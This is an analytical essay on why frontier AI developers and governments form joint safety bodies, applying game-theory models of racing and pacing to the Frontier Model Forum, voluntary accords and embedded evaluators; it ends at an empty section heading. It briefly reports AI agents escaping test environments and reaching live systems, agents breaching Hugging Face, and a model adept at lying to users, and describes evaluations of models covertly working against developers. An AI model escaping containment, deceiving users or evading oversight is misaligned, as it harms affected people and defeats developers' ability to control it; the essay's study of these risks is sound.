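# Why AI Developers and Governments Form Coalitions and Joint Safety Bodies

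## The joint bodies and what an explanation must predict

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Governments compete with one another over the technology. Yet since 2023 both have created joint bodies on AI safety, meaning standing forums, standards organisations, accords and networks through which developers or governments act together to limit the harm AI systems might do. People disagree about why these rivals cooperate. Members mostly cite a common danger. Outsiders have suggested less flattering motives, such as wanting to look responsible or to write the rules before a legislature does, and governments have aims of their own.

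Joint bodies fall into four kinds, distinguished by who their members are and what binds them to their commitments. An industry forum has only companies as members and works through research, discussion and published guidance. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, which four companies founded on 26 July 2023. A self-regulatory standards body is also run by the industry, but it writes rules for its members and checks whether they comply. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report of 24 September 2026 that the three developers want to open such a body by early 2027, modelled on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A voluntary accord is a set of promises that companies make to a government without statutory backing. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed one with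 President Trump on 29 September 2026. The fourth kind is a network of governments' own testing institutes. The main example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

One company can belong to several of these. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all helped found the Forum, signed the accord and are planning the standards body.

### The Frontier Model Forum

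Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum the week after President Biden met seven AI companies, including these four, to seek voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI*. The joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) listed four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with policymakers and academics, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum has since dropped the last aim. In September 2026, its *Our mission* page listed three mandates (best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information-sharing) and emphasized severe risks to the public, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber attacks.

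The conditions of entry have become more exact over time. In 2023 a member had to develop and deploy frontier models, show "strong commitment" to their safety and be willing to take part. The announcement defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excluded every model already on the market. For membership the Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader and still qualify. The Forum chose this wider definition to include more of the organisations that could contribute to its work. The threshold still rises over time, as newer models reach 12 months of wide deployment.

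Capability alone does not qualify a company to join the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Membership* page as of mid-2025, a company must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life and that a review may delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. A company can meet the review condition even if its reviews have never delayed or suspended a release.

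Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's dated news list. In mid-2025 its membership page listed six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2026 the Forum's home page named only the four founders, but an Amazon executive endorsed a new Forum publication at about the same time. No one from Meta did. The home page may well have been out of date, and a missing endorsement doesn't prove that Meta had left, so the six companies listed in 2025 are the last firm count.

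The Forum mostly produces documents, grants and channels of communication. Its AI Safety Fund began a first round of research grants in April 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement, and in April 2025 it began a series of technical reports on frontier AI safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* credits the Forum with "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. This is the Forum's own account, and each company still writes and applies its own framework. The Forum's latest addition is a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Forum presented the scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*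 and opened it to public comment until 21 December 2026.

None of this is binding. The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees its executive director. The founders had promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the mission page doesn't mention one. Neither that page nor the membership page lists any power to inspect a model, fine a member or hold back a release. Member firms would have to grant the Forum any such power over themselves.

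### Free riding, defection and Nash equilibrium

Whether the lack of penalties matters depends on what the members are trying to do together. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to tell. Suppose two firms, A and B, promise each other to finish a set of safety tests before they release a model. Each can keep the promise or defect, which means breaking it, openly or secretly. In each cell below, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets, with values chosen only for illustration. The temptation, *t*, is what a firm gets if it skips the tests and releases early while the other keeps its promise.

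| | B keeps | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| **A defects** | *t*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose *t* is 4. If B keeps its word, A gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by keeping its word and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had kept their word. Mutual defection is the table's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this case the prisoner's dilemma.

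Now let *t* be 2, perhaps because an accident with an untested model would hurt the firm that released it. A then does best by matching B. If both keep their word, A gets 3 rather than the 2 it would get by defecting, and if both defect, A gets 1 rather than the 0 it would get by keeping its word. This gives two Nash equilibria, one in which both keep their word and one in which both defect, and the problem is reaching the better one. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep its word. A's expected payoff is 3*p* if it keeps its word and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it defects. Keeping its word is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above one half. A forum where firms meet and compare their testing plans can raise *p* above one half without punishing anyone.

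It cannot do the same when *t* is 4. The expected payoff is then 3*p* for keeping and 1 + 3*p* for defecting, so defecting stays ahead by 1 however much A trusts B. Keeping becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change. A fine larger than 1 on any firm that defects would change them enough, and so might the prospect of retaliation if the two firms expect to deal with each other again.

Some agreements give no party a reason to break them. If two companies rate the same jailbreak on different scales, they cannot compare their ratings. They may disagree about whose scale to adopt, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by quietly using another.

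A related difficulty is free riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it. Unlike a defector, a free rider may never have promised anything. The problem is easiest to see with more than two firms. Suppose five developers can each spend 2 on safety research, and each contribution is worth 1 to each of the five. If all contribute, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. A developer that stays out while the other four pay gets 4. If all five reason this way, nobody pays and everybody gets 0. Outsiders can free ride on the Forum's published reports because anyone can read them for free. Only members receive the threat information that members exchange, but a member can defect by taking the others' warnings without disclosing its own weaknesses.

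By this reasoning, a body without penalties should do best at work where cheating brings little gain, such as setting common terms and scales. The Forum's listed outputs fit this prediction fairly well, and they include no joint limit on what a member may build or release. But this is weak evidence, because most trade associations produce guidance and grants, whatever their members' reasons for joining, and nobody has measured *t* for a real developer. Much of the disagreement over joint bodies comes from disagreement about how large *t* is.

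### Four questions for every explanation

An explanation that fits any conduct explains nothing, so each candidate must predict the same four things: who joins and who stays out, when the body forms, how strict its rules are, and what happens when a member merges, splits or leaves.

Which actors join each joint body, and which stay out, is the easiest of these to observe. Meta was a member of the Forum in mid-2025, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). xAI was not on the Forum's 2025 list, although its head, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed a call to slow frontier development in September 2026, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Concern for safety alone does not explain either case well without a further premise, such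 as that companies accept loose bodies and resist strict ones.

Timing is harder to interpret, because the Forum's founding date alone cannot show whether danger or the threat of legislation led to it. An account based on danger implies that bodies form after new evidence of harm or a jump in capability, and an account based on law implies that they form when legislation seems likely. The Forum appeared within days of a White House meeting on safeguards, which favours the legal account. It also appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when many researchers had become more worried about the technology, which favours the account based on danger.

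The strictness of a joint body depends on what its rules demand, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach, so a body can be strict in one respect and lax in another. The Forum sets detailed conditions for companies that want to join, but its public terms for existing members amount to taking part and paying. We would expect this pattern if the founders wanted to shut out competitors, but also if rivals share sensitive information only with firms they have vetted.

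The question about mergers and departures arises because the table above treats firms A and B as fixed, but companies can merge or split. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so one of the Forum's four founding companies grew out of another. A merger can combine two firms' promises into one or drop one of them, and a team that leaves to start a rival is not automatically bound by its old employer's commitments. The Forum's membership page requires three years of funding but has no term covering that commitment if the company changes ownership.

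### Stated reasons and inferred causes

The Forum's founders gave their reasons in the 2023 announcement. Kent Walker of Google cited sharing technical expertise, and Brad Smith of Microsoft cited companies' responsibility to keep AI safe and under human control. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said developers urgently needed to find common ground on safety practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the Forum to coordinate best practices and share research. None of the four gave avoiding regulation as a reason. But the founders were open about seeking influence on policy, writing that they wanted to feed into work at the G7, the OECD and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council.

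Others have inferred the companies' motives from their conduct. In 2023, AIwire reported critics' concerns that self-regulation by the largest companies could be creating a new generation of technology monopolies. Similar suspicions arose in September 2026, when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports. His suspicion has some basis, because a joint standard can raise costs for newcomers. But companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would need the same waiver, so their motive can't be inferred from the request alone.

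Better evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead a company to act differently. If a proposed law fails, a company that joined only to prevent it should lose interest, while one that fears the danger should carry on. The rules are also evidence, particularly whether they cost the founders as much as they cost smaller firms. Internal records would help most, since minutes and emails written before an announcement may contain reasons the announcement leaves out, but they usually become public only through lawsuits and official inquiries.

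Promises that become hard to keep are also informative. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November placed staff from four outside organisations in the company on narrower terms (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards yet exist.

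One would expect this gap between promise and programme both from a company that wanted credit for openness while giving up little and from one that meant its promise but then ran into the ordinary difficulty of letting outsiders see its secrets. If access kept widening after public attention had moved elsewhere, that would favour OpenAI's own account.

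## Coordination among rivals who face a common danger

In the previous section's two-firm table, each company chooses once, but real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to each other's choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this repeated contest and ask when two firms that care only about profit will slow down without a government forcing them to. The common danger that members of joint bodies cite can explain their cooperation only if, for each firm, it outweighs the gain from getting ahead.

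### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm in the model picks a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so it can stop growing but never shrinks. The safety threshold also rises, at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. It can represent the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the probability of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) stays level or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, no matter which firm was ahead. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the risk at once, because the existing models stay dangerous until safety catches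 up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed *g* and never run any risk. Their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β), so the whole stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) per unit of present profit. If they race, both advance at speed 1 and profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the firms face a hazard that may rise as they move further from safety. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing one. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + effective hazard) per unit of present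 profit.

Comparing the two formulas shows that racing together is worth more than pacing together when the effective hazard is below a first cutoff of (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing.

The second cutoff concerns a firm that slows down alone. It gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own profit growth, and its rival's progress goes on hurting it as before. Holding back against a rival that always races therefore pays only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The equilibria in the table are Nash equilibria that hold from any position the two firms might reach. (The technical name is a Markov perfect equilibrium.)

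| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Range when α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/(2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.345, so both firms would be about 16% better off pacing. Yet racing is also an equilibrium. In their example, one firm starts slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival draws level and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448. The brief period of greater safety doesn't make up for the lost lead, so a leader that expects its rival to race will race as well.

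The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide. If neither firm lost anything from the other's progress (β = 0), the two cutoffs would coincide and neither firm would need to know what the other was going to do. Danger gives both firms a reason to slow down, but each waits for the other because its competitor's progress would harm it.

Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for the chance of disaster, so the firms face no dilemma and meeting in a forum could not change their choice. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the firms also discount the future heavily enough and start level at the threshold, racing is the only outcome, whatever promises or threats they make. The firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to other people because they lose only their own profits. If they counted any of that harm as their own loss, pacing would be easier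 to sustain.

### What a joint body could do in the middle region

In the middle region, a joint body would not need the power to fine anyone. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can sustain pacing. Both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so neither firm has to act against its own interest to carry it out. But each firm must expect the other to start by pacing, and meetings, common definitions and published plans can help create that expectation. Each must also be able to see if the other stops pacing, which requires someone to observe how capable each firm's models are.

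A joint body could also try to lower the cutoffs. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and safety advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms move from the middle region into the one where pacing is the only equilibrium. A research fund like the Frontier Model Forum's helps lower the cutoffs if its grants speed up safety work. But when the hazard rises linearly with distance, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

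The timing of an agreement matters because firms may be less willing to slow down once capabilities have far outrun safety, even if the gap causes alarm. A higher risk of disaster at any given gap favours pacing, but a wider gap can work against it. Two equally advanced firms that are slightly above the safety threshold will pause and let safety catch up. If they are far above it, they would face a long wait, during which they would forgo growth and still be exposed to disaster, so both do better by racing on.

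Whether a firm is ahead or behind also matters. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may hold back and wait for it. A laggard could oppose a general slowdown today and still join one later, so we can't tell from its opposition alone which region it thinks it is in.

Some forms of cooperation are less safe than others. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an arrangement in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing, although the firms in their main example discount the future too heavily for this to work. A joint body that served only its members' profits might therefore choose an arrangement more dangerous than pacing.

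### When rivals cannot see internal models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capabilities as they grow. But developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, *L*, before a model becomes visible. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing still fails, whatever the delay. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any delay, because a firm would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. Between the cutoffs, provided that the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff at any distance, pacing holds only while the delay stays within a limit, *L*\*.

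With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives pacing a value of 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.372 if it takes 0.2 units of time to notice, and 0.410 if it takes a full unit. The two are equal at a delay of about 0.61, and with any longer delay a firm does better by cheating. This figure can't be converted into months, since nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for a real developer. But it shows how an agreement could fail simply because developers began keeping their models internal for longer, which would delay detection, even if the danger and what each firm wants stayed the same.

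Some evidence suggests that the delay matters in practice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on Anthropic's research speed, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the scores of unreleased models are included. A rival that watched only Anthropic's releases could have missed the acceleration.

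This part of the model assumes that hidden AI models earn nothing and endanger nobody until their developer deploys them, which fits 2026 poorly. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments, and in some cases the agents reached live systems. If internal models are dangerous as well, a developer racing in secret takes on risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But internal models that help with research could let that developer build a lead faster than the formula allows. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

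### The calls for pacing

The idea of pacing had public backing before Fudenberg and Koh wrote about it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Fudenberg and Koh cite. The employees asked the US government to back international work on tools for controlling how fast the most capable systems advance. Their signatures did not commit any company to anything. Their request for tools fits the model well, since an agreement to pace does little if nobody can check it.

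In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei cited an attack in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also cited the risk from swarms of misaligned agents and the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. According to Fladgate, he proposed third-party evaluators with permanent access to each developer, coordination among developers on common safety standards (for which he wanted an antitrust waiver), and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The evaluators would make developers' conduct visible, and the common standards would help each developer know what to expect of the others.

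Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the call, as did Musk. These endorsements are weak evidence that their firms intend to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm always gains when its rival slows down, because the rival's capability cuts into its profit, so even a firm that means to race has reason to speak in favour of pacing. Such statements might still help to shift expectations in the middle region, where a firm that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too, but they would change nothing below the lower cutoff.

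Musk also proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. It then emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to probe each other's models for weaknesses. Under the terms Fladgate describes, each would get access to the other's commercially available models, and neither would keep the other's data. Such tests could expose weak safeguards in products already on sale, but they would not reveal a more capable model that either company had not released.

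Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In terms of the model, he placed the industry above the upper cutoff, where each firm holds back for its own sake and a joint body adds little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) partly tests the general claim. It models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots, which lose money when the chatbot gives bad advice or offends a customer. Competition pushes those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider may invest too little because its customers keep part of the gain from a safer AI model. The incentives are therefore real but can be weakest at the company that trains the AI model. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, which Amodei was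 writing about, so it counts against Zuckerberg's argument without refuting it.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had decided on its own not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that internal tests had found adept at lying to users. Its head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". A company might make the same decision because it feared a disaster or because it didn't want to sell a faulty product. By late November OpenAI had released two later models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). Cancelling a release is also different from slowing development. A company that keeps a capable model in-house and goes on improving it prolongs the time in which its rivals can't see what it has.

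### Embedded evaluators as monitors

Evaluators who work inside a developer could shorten that period. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as an example. Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since begun admitting them, on different terms.

Anthropic went first, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices,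 but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may object to these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

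Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference that seems especially important is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, while banks don't pick their examiners. Experts have raised this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

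On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors face limits on their contact with employees and on what they can publish. Apollo is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

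Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because it was voluntary, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had tied it to a different promise, the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments "support our commitments" under that accord, whose signatories agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls. An accord signed with a president may bind a company more firmly than a chief executive's statement, but this one requires less than Altman had offered.

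There is a further difficulty if the purpose is to support pacing. The four assignments concern how OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards work:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It will probably also test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
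- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the assessors is tasked with measuring how quickly OpenAI's capabilities are growing, which a rival would need to know before agreeing to slow down. An evaluator can report that a company's safeguards are sound even while the company is racing. Good safeguards still matter whether or not developers are pacing themselves, and in the model they would count as progress in safety.

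METR did measure the speed of AI development at Anthropic, in a separate project that began before the pledges. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown while the assessment was under way.

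This may be hypocrisy, but a sincere company in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region would act the same way, because a firm that would rather pace still races while it expects its rivals to. The comparison also covers a long period, most of it before the essay, so it can't show whether Anthropic changed course afterwards. Anthropic's conduct once its rivals had visibly slowed would help tell hypocrisy from sincerity, but by late November nobody had been able to observe that. The pledges that the two companies had begun to carry out gave outsiders access but didn't limit anyone's speed.

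The same assessment shows how hard it is for a developer to let competitors see how fast it is moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't face this problem, because a firm that watches a rival learns about its progress but not its methods.

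An evaluator can shorten the delay before rivals learn how capable a developer's models are by publishing the level of capability without the method, though the rivals then have to trust the evaluator. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its team at Anthropic is not allowed to share what it learns, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI therefore learns only what METR publishes, and may have to wait as long as the gap between one publication and the next.

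In November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity in pre-training had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A company can publish its perplexity without revealing how it achieved that result. But pre-training is only the first stage of training, and a developer that agreed to slow its improvement there could still focus on later stages, such as reinforcement learning. The numbers would also be comparable only if developers tested on the same text.

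Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. If that continues, even an evaluator with complete access might be unable to tell one developer with any confidence whether a rival had slowed down.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

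Other models give a bleaker picture of what a common danger can do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophic risk.

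When the other country is cautious, a country does better by accelerating only if its expected gain from doing so, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is larger than *c*. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 1.6. If *c* is 1, a country gets 6 when both are cautious, 6.6 when it alone accelerates, 5 when both accelerate and 3.4 when it alone is cautious. Accelerating is better whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of 6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone yields only 4.6, less than the 6 from mutual caution, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration.

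At high danger, RAND's countries face the same problem of expectations as Fudenberg and Koh's firms in the middle region. The two models differ at low danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms prefer to race together because each one's profits grow as both advance, so they would not want even an enforceable agreement to slow down. RAND's countries would value such an agreement highly, because accelerating together adds cost without changing their chances of winning. Whether a joint body without penalties is useless or merely too weak therefore depends partly on whether its members are pursuing a growing market or a single prize.

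RAND's model also has no region where caution is the only equilibrium. If either country accelerates, both bear the full cost *c*, so a country whose rival has accelerated gains nothing by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

They then let the contest run over many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round and with smaller returns from AI in the meantime. When each country fixes its speed for the whole contest, mutual caution is an equilibrium if the cautious country's interim return exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*). With the first set of numbers above, the required margin is 0.6 when *p* is one half and about 0.07 when *p* is 0.9, so caution is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off. If countries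 can instead respond to each other's past conduct, then for *p* close enough to 1, mutual caution can be sustained if interim returns are higher when both are cautious than when both accelerate. But a country can punish a breach only if it can detect one, and Abraham and colleagues conclude, much as Fudenberg and Koh do, that cooperation needs some means of verification.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) recounts the harshest result, from a 2025 model by Tan in which each of two firms decides whether to go first or let its rival go first. Suppose the technology is worth 6, the follower gets a quarter of that value and the leader the rest, and building first costs 1. There is an even chance that the technology proves safe, and a disaster costs each firm 4. The leader can expect 2.25 − 2 − 1, or −0.75, and the follower 0.75 − 2, or −1.25. Both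 expect to lose, but the leader loses less, so both rush to be first. The disaster costs each firm an expected 2 whether it leads or follows, so this shared cost gives neither a reason to let the other go first. With the other numbers unchanged, the firms race at an expected loss whenever the technology is worth between 4 and 8.

These models differ mainly in what they assume a firm expects to happen if it holds back. A firm that expects its rival to build the dangerous system anyway will treat the danger as unavoidable and consider only who profits. If it believes its own restraint may lead the rival to stop as well, it can see holding back as a way to reduce the danger. A joint body has to convince firms that their restraint may be matched before they are committed to the race.

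### Unknown hazard and unequal danger

In all three models the participants agree on how large the danger is, but much of the argument among real developers is about its size. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, dismissed warnings of existential risk as unscientific, although he said that laboratories which cannot contain their experiments should shut down. Suppose one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example estimates the effective hazard at 0.9 and its rival estimates it at 0.3. The first would pace if it expected its rival to do the same. The second thinks only racing makes sense, and it would need evidence about the hazard itself to change its mind, because no assurance about the first firm's conduct would be enough. A joint body therefore has a third task, to produce findings about the danger that rivals accept. The Frontier Model Forum's research and threat-sharing could serve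 this task without any agreement on speed.

Fudenberg and Koh also treat the speed of safety progress as given, but developers fund much of the safety research themselves, so each has an incentive to free ride on the others. Kapelko proposes a voluntary intermediary that would arrange for developers to share computing power and data, charge them a fee matched to the resulting acceleration, and spend the money on alignment research. He shows that the scheme can end the reckless racing in Tan's model in finite time, but only if the research doesn't also make the systems much more capable. If it does, the fund can speed up the race.

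The assumption of equal danger may be the most doubtful. A disaster that ends every developer's profits is an extreme case, and the incidents of 2026 were nothing like it. The breach of Hugging Face hurt a company outside the race, and California has since sued OpenAI, citing that attack among 80 incidents it described as a loss of control. A developer that bears most of the loss it causes has its own reason to be careful and needs no pact with its rivals. If the loss falls on outsiders who cannot recover it, neither the developer nor its rivals have much reason to slow down.

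A common danger best explains cooperation when one developer's failure would badly damage all of them. The theoretical models include only two firms, and if there were a third, two firms that paced their development could still be ruined by one that did not. Fear of a shared catastrophe can explain why developers talk about pacing and have begun to admit evaluators. But the evidence so far shows no slowdown for it to explain. Developers have made promises and allowed some outside access, while the only one with a published measurement of its speed has been getting faster.

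## Reputation and signalling

Even an AI accident that falls far short of a catastrophe can hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. Customers, investors and legislators often can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they may trust all developers less after one company's failure. Rivals who fear this have a reason to make one another safer. But a careful developer might instead try to distinguish itself, for example by joining a body that a careless developer would find too demanding. These two motives call for different kinds of joint body, though people tend to confuse them because both concern reputation.

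### A reputation that rivals share

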